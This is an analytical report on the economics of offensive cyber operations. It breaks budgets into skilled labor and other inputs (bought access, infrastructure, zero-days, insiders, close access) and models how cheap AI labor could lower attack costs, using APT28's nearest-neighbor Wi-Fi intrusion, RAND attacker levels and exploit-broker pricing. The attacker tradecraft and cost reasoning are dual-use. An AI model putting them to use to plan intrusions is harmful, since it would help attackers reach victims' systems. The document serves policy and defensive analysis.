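# Non-labor inputs in attacker budgets: access, infrastructure, zero-days and human intelligence

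## What a hacking operation needs besides skilled people

An offensive cyber operation is an organized attempt to enter computer systems without the owner's permission, usually to steal information and sometimes to alter or destroy it. Criminal groups run them for money, while intelligence services and military commands run them for secrets or sabotage. Much of the work requires skill, such as studying the target, writing and testing software, navigating an unfamiliar network and making sense of the stolen information. An operation's direct labor is the work of the people the attacker pays to run it.

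A hacking operation also needs non-labor inputs, meaning anything its own staff's work does not supply. It may buy access to the target from another criminal, rent servers, pay for knowledge of a software flaw, bribe an employee or send someone to the building. The attacker has to pay for some of these inputs each time but already owns others.

The distinction between skilled labor and other inputs matters more in practice now that AI systems do part of the skilled work. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Development*, a public catalog of what attackers build, buy or steal to support an intrusion, already lists generative AI tools, with uses ranging from researching a target to helping with malicious code. If skilled work becomes cheaper, an operation's total cost falls only in proportion to that work's share of it.

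*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a state's hacking capability into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure, and ranks people first. Besides programmers, these people include linguists, lawyers, strategists and analysts who know the target's country, as well as staff who register accounts and buy tools from private companies.

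### One intrusion, stage by stage

A break-in at an organization in Washington, D.C., shows where a hacking operation uses different inputs. APT28, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence, broke in to get intelligence on Ukraine. The security company Volexity spent a month and a half investigating for the victim, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*.

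APT28 began by trying likely passwords on accounts for the target's internet-facing services, according to the United Nations University (UNU). This stage took direct labor and a little infrastructure (some machines to send the guesses from). The group obtained working credentials but still had no foothold, because the services also required a second proof of identity.

The stolen credentials did work on the organization's Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi signal carries only a short distance, so exploiting this would ordinarily have meant sending someone with an antenna. Russian military intelligence had tried that in 2018, when, according to TechSpot, officials caught Russian spies trying to hack the Wi-Fi of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague with equipment hidden in the trunk of a car.

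In Washington the group stayed away from the target and instead broke into organizations near it. There it looked for computers that had both a wired and a wireless connection, and used them to join the target's Wi-Fi. The chain ran through as many as three networks. The group needed initial access several times at this stage and produced all of it itself, then used each neighbor's network as infrastructure for the next step. Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, concluded that the attack amounted to a close-access operation without the risk of anyone being identified or detained.

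Once inside, the intruders mostly used software already on the victims' machines. They also used an exploit for the flaw CVE-2022-38028. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* classes it as a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the vendor, while TechTarget calls it previously known. Both descriptions can be right, because the label depends on the date. The campaign began in February 2022, and the flaw had long been public by the time the press wrote about the campaign in late 2024. The last stage, theft, needs infrastructure again, since the data must travel to a machine the attacker controls.

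APT28 thus replaced a physical team with more hours of remote hacking. If attackers can do this often, cheap skilled labor would let them avoid some purchases and risks as well as lower their wage bill. But one case is limited evidence, and the method depended on having neighbors the group could hack and a Wi-Fi network with a weaker login than the target's other services.

### The five inputs

Initial access is a first foothold in the target's network, such as a valid login or a machine already running the attacker's software. Attackers obtain it themselves or buy it from initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access. According to MITRE ATT&CK, some groups also share compromised systems in partnerships.

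Command-and-control infrastructure consists of the servers, domain names and relays through which an attacker directs compromised machines and copies data out of them. A long operation needs this infrastructure throughout. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes malware that intruders used to keep their access to American law firms and software companies, among others. Smeets distinguishes control infrastructure, which attackers generally abandon after a failed operation, from preparatory infrastructure, which they keep. Preparatory infrastructure includes databases of possible targets and the cyber range, a simulated network on which staff train and test their tools.

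An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the vendor does not know about and has not patched. An N-day exploit uses a publicly known flaw and works against unpatched systems. Attackers often have to combine several flaws to reach one target.

Insiders are people with a legitimate role in the target organization who help the attacker for money, under pressure or because the attacker planted them there. Smeets cites the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, in which a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel gather intelligence on the centrifuges.

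Close access means physically putting a person or device near or inside the target. Examples are the car in The Hague and the Dutch mole, who was also an insider.

Attackers can often make, buy or steal the same input. MITRE ATT&CK has separate entries for developing an exploit and obtaining one, and for renting a server and hijacking someone else's. A group that finds its own software flaws and hijacks servers has high labor costs and few purchases, while a group that buys everything has low labor costs and many purchases, although much of what it buys may be other people's labor.

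RAND (2024), in a study by the American policy research organization of how attackers might steal the learned parameters of an AI model, offers a broader inventory. It lists 38 attack vectors, or single techniques that bring an attacker closer to the goal, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
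- AI-specific attack vectors
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access to systems
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

RAND interviewed 32 experts about how feasible each technique was for attackers of different strength. Their views varied little on the first four categories, which are ordinary digital security, but a great deal on the last four, where insiders, physical presence and state powers matter most. The ratings measure feasibility, not price, but they show that expert opinion is much less settled on the inputs that skilled programmers cannot supply on their own.

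### RAND's five levels of attacker resources

RAND defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to compare attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, uses the same levels and reproduces their definitions in full. The table condenses those definitions.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in hand |
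|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; no access, except for insiders |
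| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same state resources |

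The levels rate individual operations rather than the groups that run them, so a capable criminal group counts as OC3 when it concentrates on one victim but OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful. OC3 covers the widest mix of attackers. It also includes the lone insider, such as a senior researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems.

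The last column matters most for an account of costs because it lists the attacker's endowments, meaning the infrastructure and access that the attacker already has and does not pay for from the operation's budget. RAND gives an OC4 operation up to $10 million and vast infrastructure, so the $10 million does not include the cost of building that infrastructure. RAND cautions that for states with large existing investments, one more attack costs much less than the full cost of developing the capability. Some endowments can hardly be bought. A criminal group with $10 million would still lack a state's legal cover and its access to telephone and internet traffic.

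RAND is open about the compression. Attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure, and the study folds all of these into "a single scale". Each level includes everything that the levels below it can do. This serves the purpose of the study, which was to match defenses to attackers. It serves a cost breakdown less well, because a reader cannot tell how much of the $1 million at OC3 goes to pay and how much to purchases. Exploits do not appear in the definitions at all, either as a purchase or as something in hand. Insiders and close access enter at OC4 only through the staff, as people with experience in human intelligence and physical operations. The 100 people of an OC4 operation are therefore not 100 hackers, and an AI system that replaced every hacker among them would leave other salaries in place. (Divided among them, $10 million comes to $100,000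 each before the operation buys anything.)

Attackers at the lower levels can also use insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who count 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, asked 20 experts about threats to algorithmic insights. The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible from OC1 to OC5. The ratings are rough because the researchers converted yes-or-no judgments to a five-point scale, and know-how leaks through conversation more easily than most other targets of theft. Still, the ratings indicate that human help can cost almost nothing, as when an employee says too much at a conference or a former employee carries knowledge away.

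### Counting assets apart from money

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes instead of a single scale: technical skill with AI models, existing expertise in the field of the attack, group structure, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time spent on the plan, including preparation. An evaluator rates each attribute separately, so a small extremist cell can score low on money and infrastructure but high on expertise and time, a profile that RAND's scale cannot represent.

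Two of the six directly concern budgets. Operational infrastructure covers the physical and digital assets that the attacker can already use, and financial capacity covers what the attacker could still acquire. Infrastructure has four tiers, in ascending order: publicly available resources, restricted resources that a third party can withdraw, purpose-built assets that the attacker controls, and large permanent facilities. Financial capacity has five tiers, ranging from below $1,000 to above $10 million.

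Zhang's separation is the better starting point for a cost account because it neither treats what an attacker already has as free nor counts it as current spending. However, the financial tiers are based mainly on what terrorists spent on plots, with hacking costs as a spot check, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary for lack of data. That tier is also broad enough to include both an $11 million operation and a $1 billion one. Zhang has no separate attribute for access to the target, and counts an insider's position as a form of privileged infrastructure.

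Neither scheme divides a budget into wages and purchases, but AI's effect on the total cost of an operation depends on that division. If AI systems did the skilled work of an intrusion for a small fraction of today's pay, the wage bill would shrink. The foothold, the servers, the exploit, the bribe and the person on site would still cost the same, except where cheap labor could also produce them or make them unnecessary.

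## When a purchased input is someone else's labor

The same vulnerability research appears in a hacking group's budget as salary if the group employs the researcher, and as a purchase if it buys the finished exploit. Cheap AI labor could lower the cost in both cases, so the division between wages and purchases is only a rough guide to how much of a budget could shrink.

### Labor and the four parts of a price

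In an attack budget, labor is any task a person performs for the operation that someone else with the same skills could perform with the same result. The form of payment does not matter. Labor includes the direct labor of the operation's own staff and embodied labor, which is the seller's work that the attacker pays for through the price of a purchased input. A criminal who works alone also supplies labor, even though he draws no wage. His labor is worth roughly what he could have earned elsewhere.

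This definition excludes payments for a person's identity or position. For example, an attacker who pays a guard to let a stranger into a server room is paying for the guard's position, since the work takes only a few seconds.

The price of a purchased input can therefore have four parts:

price = embodied labor + scarcity premium + risk premium + remainder

The scarcity premium is what the seller can charge above the cost of production because few others can supply the thing or because the buyer gets it exclusively. The risk premium compensates someone for risking arrest, exposure or worse. The remainder pays for things that skilled work alone can't supply, such as a person in the right building, the legal power to compel a company, a position on a communications network, hardware and electricity.

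AI directly replaces the labor that went into a purchased input. It also erodes a scarcity premium that comes from a shortage of skilled people, because more suppliers can enter the market, but not one that comes from exclusive ownership of a product. A risk premium disappears only when nobody has to take the risk. The rest of the price remains unless the attacker finds a way around it, as APT28 did when it hacked its target's neighbors instead of sending someone with an antenna.

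Buyers usually see only the total price, so any split of a real price is an estimate. Four cases show how much the proportions vary.

| Input | Labor | Scarcity | Risk | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit bought from a broker | Finding the flaw, writing and testing the exploit | High | Theft and approaches by foreign governments | Very little |
| Network of hijacked home routers | Finding, hijacking and replacing routers | Low | Arrest of the operator | Devices and home internet connections |
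| Salaried officer who recruits a source | Research, planning, reporting | High, because few people have the source's access | Arrest, above all of the source | The source's trust and position |
| State's tap on a telephone company | Installing equipment, sorting and translating calls | Does not arise, because the state does not buy the access | Almost none at home | Legal authority and the company's network |

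### An exploit bought from a broker

Most of what goes into an exploit is labor. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) estimates that an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time engineering and research. A researcher reads the product's code for mistakes, works out whether a flaw is useful, and tests how reliably the exploit works, on which versions, and whether it alerts the target. The time estimate rests on three interviews in a secretive trade, one of them with DeSombre Bernsen's husband, as she discloses. At an assumed $200,000 a year, six to eighteen months of this work costs $100,000 to $300,000.

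A former official of the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and the final customer could pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Brokers' commissions explain little of that gap. People in the industry told the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project, which studies the trade in hacking tools, that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent. Three brokers at 15 percent would raise $100,000 to about $152,000, and passing $750,000 would take fifteen. Both accounts are anecdotal, but if they are roughly right, most of the difference is a scarcity premium that goes to whoever knows a government buyer.

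AI could in principle do most of the researcher's work, which would also reduce the part of the scarcity premium that comes from skill. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well. The broker's contacts would keep their value, because sales depend on reputation and personal trust.

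Exclusive access to a flaw is less secure because independent researchers increasingly find the same one. A buyer who learns that someone else has it cannot tell whether the seller sold it twice or another researcher found it. If many AI systems searched the same products, duplicate discoveries would probably become more common, and buyers might pay less for a promise of exclusivity.

If a company used AI in place of vulnerability researchers, the risk premium would fall only partly. North Korea has targeted these researchers since 2022 to steal their tools, and most people leave the profession within a decade. Using AI would expose fewer people, but thieves would still want the company's exploits.

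### A network of hijacked home routers

An attacker can make traffic appear to come from ordinary households by sending it through home routers. Someone has to find vulnerable routers, take them over and replace those that their owners reset or throw away. Smeets describes similar work with legitimate web servers, where an organization may run a set of operations just to capture machines for later use.

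The routers, electricity and home connections are not labor, but their owners supply them unknowingly and without payment. Nearly all of the builder's cost is therefore labor, and AI could in principle do nearly all of that labor. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI agents to make it worthwhile to attack barely maintained systems that earlier attackers ignored because each took too much manual effort. This is a forecast in a position paper, but neglected routers fit the description well.

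An attacker who rents such a network also pays for the operator's risk and profit. Renting can still be cheap because the operator can serve several customers with the same machines. The Atlantic Council reports that resellers in the spyware trade lease private networks and domain hosting to more than one vendor.

### An intelligence officer who recruits a source

An intelligence officer draws a salary, so the whole cost looks like direct labor, and much of the job is replaceable. Officers research possible sources, plan meetings and write reports. AI systems could do a good part of that work, and might also handle written contact with a source.

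The salary, however, buys neither the source's trust nor the source's position. The source comes to trust a particular person, often over years, and may withdraw that trust when a stranger takes over. The Dutch mole's position was a cover as a mechanic, and Smeets writes that the intelligence the mole helped collect went into updating and installing the Stuxnet virus. A service pays such a source mostly for the danger and for access that few other people have, and little for hours worked.

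An estimate of what AI could save is therefore too high if it counts the officer's whole salary as replaceable labor, and too low if it counts the whole price of an exploit as a non-labor purchase. Counting other state employees' salaries in full would also overstate the savings. For example, legal experts helped plan Operation Glowing Symphony, U.S. Cyber Command's 2016 operation against the Islamic State's use of the internet, by specifying its notification plan, mission checklist and authorization process. AI could draft such documents, but the government would still need an official with the authority to approve the operation.

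### A state's tap on a telephone company

A domestic telephone tap depends least on skilled work. The law compels the company to cooperate, and the company's network already carries the calls. People still have to install equipment and then sort, translate and interpret what it collects. AI could do much of the sorting and translating, but it could not give the state its power over the company. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal in secret, and warns that organizations will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

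A state has to work for the same position abroad. The British intelligence agency GCHQ had no legal power over Belgacom, a Belgian telephone and internet provider whose customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament, so it hacked the company. According to Smeets, GCHQ used its own malware to reach the routers that handled roaming customers' traffic, where it could intercept smartphone communications. The intrusion moved deeper into the network in stages during 2010 and 2011.

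The attackers at Belgacom used skilled work to get access that legal authority would have given them in their own country. The part of an input's price that doesn't pay for labor is therefore fixed only while the attacker has no alternative to that input. Where hacking is an alternative, cheaper labor also limits how much the attacker needs to pay for the input.

### Total cost and marginal cost

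The cost of an input per attack also depends on how often the attacker uses it. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that an exploit for running code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and treats that as the cost of an attack. This is misleading for states, which routinely build and maintain such capabilities and use them many times.

Suppose a capability costs $2 million to build and each operation using it costs another $150,000 in staff time and servers. An attacker who uses it once spends $2.15 million. An attacker who uses it 20 times spends an average of $250,000 per operation, of which $100,000 is a share of the construction cost. The marginal cost of one more operation is $150,000, because the attacker has already spent the $2 million.

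Reuse also reduces how much AI can save on each operation. If AI halved the cost of building the capability, an attacker who used the capability once would save $1 million, while one who used it 20 times would save $50,000 per operation. An attacker who had already built it before the cost fell would save nothing.

The marginal cost of $150,000, however, leaves out the risk that defenders will discover the capability and block it. If the chance of this is 5 percent per use, the capability lasts for 20 uses on average, and the expected loss per use is $100,000 (5 percent of the $2 million replacement cost). If the chance is 25 percent, the capability lasts for four uses on average and the expected loss rises to $500,000. Cheap AI labor would reduce this loss even for a capability that already exists, because a replacement would cost less. Attackers might then use their best tools more freely.

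Some capabilities can hardly be reused, so a single operation has to bear most of their development cost. An American University review of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* describes "target-based" operations, which require detailed knowledge of the target system and tools made for it. Stuxnet was one of these. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets recounts how the United States and Israel rebuilt the Iranian centrifuge installation with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya so they could test the code repeatedly.

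Zhuo and colleagues point out that studying a program, building an exploit and testing it cost about the same however many people use the program. Criminals have therefore concentrated on widely used software, where they can spread the cost over many victims. Cheaper labor makes the most difference when there are few victims, as with niche software or a tool for a single target.

### What the attacker already has

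An attacker's existing assets, or endowments, may need upkeep and may be lost through use. A cost account should therefore charge each operation for the upkeep and wear it causes.

AI would make some endowments much easier to acquire than others. States built their stocks of exploits and captured servers through work and purchases, so a newcomer with cheap AI labor could build the same for less than they paid. Legal power over a telephone company comes with being a state, so cheap labor does not help a newcomer acquire it. A source's trust in an intelligence service can take ten years to build, and a newcomer cannot shorten that much by adding human or AI staff.

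### Smeets's five elements

Smeets's five elements, from people to organizational structure, divide the inputs differently. *No Shortcuts* seeks to explain why many states with military cyber commands conduct few operations, so it lists what a standing force must have. The four-part split concerns what an attacker pays for in a single input, and the same payment can be classified under both schemes. Smeets's scheme puts an exploit written by a contractor under "exploits", though most of its production cost is labor. It puts the Dutch mole under "people", though much of his value lay in his position.

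According to both approaches, skilled work accounts for much of what a force needs, a good part of this work is not programming, and exploits attract too much attention. In the Hear This Idea interview, Smeets calls exploits "perhaps the least important component" of a military cyber force, because most military operations use flaws that are already public. Smeets's two types of infrastructure fit the distinction between total and marginal cost, because control infrastructure is often a recurring expense and preparatory infrastructure is mainly an investment.

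Smeets's scheme is better at showing how the elements depend on one another. Cyber commands in Germany and the Netherlands need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime. Smeets argues that they therefore struggle to recruit, train and keep good people, because their staff get little real practice. The legal right to operate affects the quality of the labor, and pricing each element separately would miss this effect.

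Smeets said he would reconsider the importance of AI if systems could do the job of a mid-level software engineer. Such a system could write malware for a cyber command as well as code for a company. He expects a qualitative change once commands use such systems often and have suitable data and infrastructure for repeated testing. The equivalent for human operators is the cyber range. He says many European ranges cost a few million and can reproduce a real network only to a limited extent, while the U.S. Army is investing a billion in one. A command that replaced its programmers with AI would still have to pay for a realistic place to test the AI's code.

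## How much of a budget cheaper labor can reach

An operation's cost consists of direct labor and other inputs. If AI lowers only the price of labor, the saving cannot exceed the labor share, which is direct labor's fraction of the total cost. This limit assumes that no labor goes into the purchased inputs and that the attacker keeps the same mix of inputs and the same number of targets. Calculating it also requires a figure for the labor share, which is hard to find.

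### The savings formula

The saving depends on three numbers: the labor share of the budget (s), the fraction of that labor AI takes over (a), and the cost of the AI relative to the people it replaces (r).

new cost / old cost = 1 − s × a × (1 − r)

If an operation costs $1 million, with a = 0.9, r = 0.05 and s = 0.8, people account for $800,000 of the cost. AI takes over $720,000 of their work and does it for $36,000. People do the remaining $80,000 of work, and the other inputs still cost $200,000. The total falls to $316,000, which makes the operation about 3.2 times cheaper. If s = 0.4, the total falls only to $658,000, or about 1.5 times cheaper. Even if AI did all of the people's work for free, the attacker would still have to pay for the other inputs, so the operation could become at most 5 times cheaper when s = 0.8 and about 1.7 times cheaper when s = 0.4.

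Once AI is this cheap, further price cuts hardly matter. With s = 0.4, free AI would save only another $18,000.

The value of r should include the cost of the AI's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when they had larger budgets of tokens, the units of text they process. An attacker may therefore choose to spend more on AI. If the AI needed four attempts at each task instead of one, r would rise from 0.05 to 0.2, and the operation with s = 0.8 would become about 2.4 times cheaper instead of 3.2. A failed attempt can also alert the defender, which hurts the attacker more than the money spent on tokens.

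The value of a is also an assumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that evidence on AI's cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Savings may be smaller on complex, context-dependent work, such as navigating an unfamiliar network.

### Amdahl's law and Hulten's theorem

Computer engineers know the same formula, with running time in place of cost, as Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a program spends 80 percent of its time on one part, and that part becomes 20 times faster, the program becomes about 4.2 times faster. No improvement to that part alone can make the program more than 5 times faster.

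Hulten's theorem, a related result for whole economies, holds that a cost saving in one activity raises total productivity roughly in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies it by combining the fraction of tasks that AI affects with the average cost saving on those tasks. He used an average gain of 27 percent and found modest effects. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with larger gains, projected from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can automate (19.9 percent) by labor's share of costs (57 percent) and an average productivity gain of 175.1 percent, which gives a total productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

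Simple multiplication works for small savings but can mislead for large ones. A worker who becomes 175.1 percent more productive does the same job in 36 percent of the time, which saves 64 percent of the labor cost. The savings formula turns that into a drop of about 7 percent in total cost. Simple multiplication gives a different result, partly because the formula holds the mix of tasks fixed, while an economy can shift toward the tasks that have become cheap. The gap would be much wider for attackers, because r = 0.05 means a 20-fold gain in productivity. The savings formula is the safer starting point, with a separate adjustment for changes in the mix.

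### What RAND's headcounts say about the labor share

RAND's definitions give people, time and money for each level of attacker, but these figures don't determine s. The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person, and paying each person that much would leave nothing for servers, exploits or bribes. The table repeats the calculation for OC3 and OC5, using assumed durations because RAND says only "several months" for OC3 and "years" for OC5.

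| Level | People and time | Wages at $100,000 a year | Wages at $200,000 a year | Budget ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 10 people, six months | $500,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, three years | $300 million | $600 million | $1 billion |

Wages come to between 30 and 200 percent of the budget, depending on the level and the salary. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so the numbers cannot all describe one payroll. The definition that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce describes an OC4 operation as "roughly less capable than or comparable to" 100 such people with a $10 million budget, so the headcount is a measure of capability. It is also unclear from the definitions whether the budget includes salaries. If it does, an OC4 operation that pays $100,000 a person has a labor share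 of 1. If salaries are extra, the share is 0.5. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.05, AI would cut the cost of the operation by a factor of 6.9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Calculating labor's share of an attacker's budget requires an itemized budget, and published totals often aren't itemized. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes an estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, a figure that combines salaries with servers, tools and access.

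Labor's share of the budget also depends on what the attacker already owns. Suppose a newcomer and an established intelligence service each need $400,000 of skilled work for an operation. The newcomer must also buy $600,000 of other inputs, while the service pays only $100,000 for upkeep and wear on what it already owns. If AI saves each of them $342,000 in labor, the newcomer's cost falls by a factor of 1.5 and the service's by a factor of 3.2, because labor makes up more of the service's marginal cost.

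### Labor inside the purchases

The formula so far treats every purchase as out of AI's reach. To correct this, let e be the embodied labor in purchased inputs, as a fraction of the operation's total cost, and let p be the fraction of the sellers' savings that reaches the attacker as lower prices. If AI takes over the same part of the sellers' work as of the attacker's, the formula becomes:

new cost / old cost = 1 − a × (1 − r) × (s + p × e)

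In the s = 0.4 case, purchases make up 60 percent of the cost. Suppose half of that is embodied labor (e = 0.3). If sellers pass on all their savings, the cost of the $1 million operation falls to about $402,000, making it 2.5 times cheaper instead of 1.5, and the limit rises from 1.7 times to 3.3. If they pass on half, the operation is 1.9 times cheaper.

Half may be too high an estimate of labor's share of the price of exploits. DeSombre Bernsen's figures imply that embodied labor makes up between 10 and 40 percent of the final price. If the whole $600,000 went on exploits like these and sellers passed on all their savings, the operation would become 1.6 to 2.2 times cheaper.

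How much of their labor savings sellers pass on to buyers depends on competition. The only seller of a working exploit can hold its price and keep the savings. If AI brings in more sellers, the price can fall by more than the labor savings, because the scarcity premium shrinks too. The labor embodied in a purchase is therefore only a rough guide to how far its price might drop.

### Cheap inputs that can stop an operation

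An input's share of cost shows how much an attacker saves when the input becomes cheaper, but not what happens when the attacker cannot get it at all. If 2 percent of a $1 million budget is for an employee's help and no employee will help, the other $980,000 may be wasted. If that $980,000 fell to $300,000, the attacker would lose less money but still lack the employee's help.

RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The cable would take up less than 0.02 percent of a $1 million budget, but someone still has to get it to the device. RAND also judged eight of its 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for attackers at levels OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible at OC4 or OC5. Those levels differ partly in money, but also in state resources and in people with experience outside computing.

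*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a similar constraint in research, citing the economist Jones's argument that steps which are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit AI's effect on the production of ideas. A bottleneck in a hacking operation can be a slow step as well as a scarce input. If the operation has to wait for a planted employee to reach the right post, finishing the malware in a day will not speed it up.

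For some attackers, labor is the main obstacle. Zhuo and colleagues assume a technically sophisticated criminal who wants money and is "constrained primarily by human labor", with no state capabilities and no privileged access to proprietary infrastructure. Cheap AI labor would greatly help this criminal. The assumption is reasonable for crime against poorly defended companies, where footholds are plentiful, but it leaves out the attackers who most need insiders or physical access.

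### Google DeepMind's costs along the attack chain

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind use cost as the central measure of how AI helps attackers. They argue that the primary risk is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that once took a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking this much as statisticians track inflation, by remeasuring the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves.

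The basket holds seven types of attack, including phishing, malware such as ransomware, and zero-day attacks. The team chose them after analyzing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It divides each attack into seven phases, looks for bottlenecks, and tests AI models on the skills those bottlenecks require. It aims to combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model.

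To find the expensive phases, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and gave them 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated what a median-skilled Google security expert would need to replicate each phase without AI, giving ranges for human-days of effort and for direct expenses such as hardware and infrastructure. Two experts reviewed seven of the cases. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them. The team priced the human-days at a salary of $500,000 and called any phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

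| Phase | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing malware or exploits) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

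SolarWinds accounts for most of the last figure. Without that case, the final phase costs $16,500 on average, and its share is 11 percent.

The savings formula also works with these shares, using a phase's share in place of labor's. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the cost of the average attack would fall by a factor of about 1.6. If AI also made reconnaissance free, the total reduction would be a factor of about 2.2. A much larger reduction would require AI to lower costs in nearly every phase.

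The survey's experts estimated effort and expenses separately, but the published averages give only one figure per phase, so they don't show labor's share. That share also depends heavily on salary. A phase that needs a fifth of a year's work and $20,000 in expenses has a labor share of 83 percent at $500,000 a year, and 50 percent at $100,000. Since many attackers earn far less than Google's experts, the survey probably overstates labor's share of their costs.

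The 10 percent threshold identifies expensive phases, which may not be the ones an attacker is unable to complete. Human-days and expenses also offer no obvious way to count something like the Dutch mole's position in the Stuxnet operation. The team uses a broader idea of a bottleneck in a separate list drawn from incident data. It includes getting a position on the network path between two parties and keeping a zero-day secret, neither of which depends only on hours of work.

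Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but in only 6.25 percent of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are far too old to describe current AI systems, but they illustrate that a single value of *a* for a whole operation hides large differences between phases. Turning a success rate into a cost also requires the price of each attempt and of the remaining human work, but the published results are mainly success rates.

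### Replacing other inputs with labor

When labor becomes cheaper, an attacker may use more of it and buy less of everything else. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily this happens. An elasticity of 2 means that if labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other inputs, an attacker seeking the same result raises the ratio of labor to those inputs by about 2 percent.

At an elasticity of zero, an operation needs its inputs in fixed proportions. If every intrusion needs one foothold that the attacker can only buy, for example, extra analysis can't replace it. The savings formula assumes fixed proportions. At an infinite elasticity, labor and the other inputs are interchangeable, and the attacker uses whichever is cheaper. A group that could either buy a foothold or break in itself, with equal results, would stop buying as soon as its own work cost less.

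Economists often describe the cases in between with a formula that has a constant elasticity, σ. Let w be the new cost of a unit of skilled work divided by the old cost. Then w = 1 − a × (1 − r), which is 0.145 in the running example.

new cost / old cost = [s × w^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and the ratio is w^s. The table shows how many times cheaper the operation becomes.

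| Elasticity of substitution | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Substitution matters most when the labor share is low, because more of the budget then goes to inputs that labor could replace. An operation with a labor share of s = 0.4 and an elasticity of substitution of 2 saves slightly more than one with s = 0.8 and fixed proportions. A low labor share is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot reduce a budget much, unless the other inputs are also hard to replace with labor.

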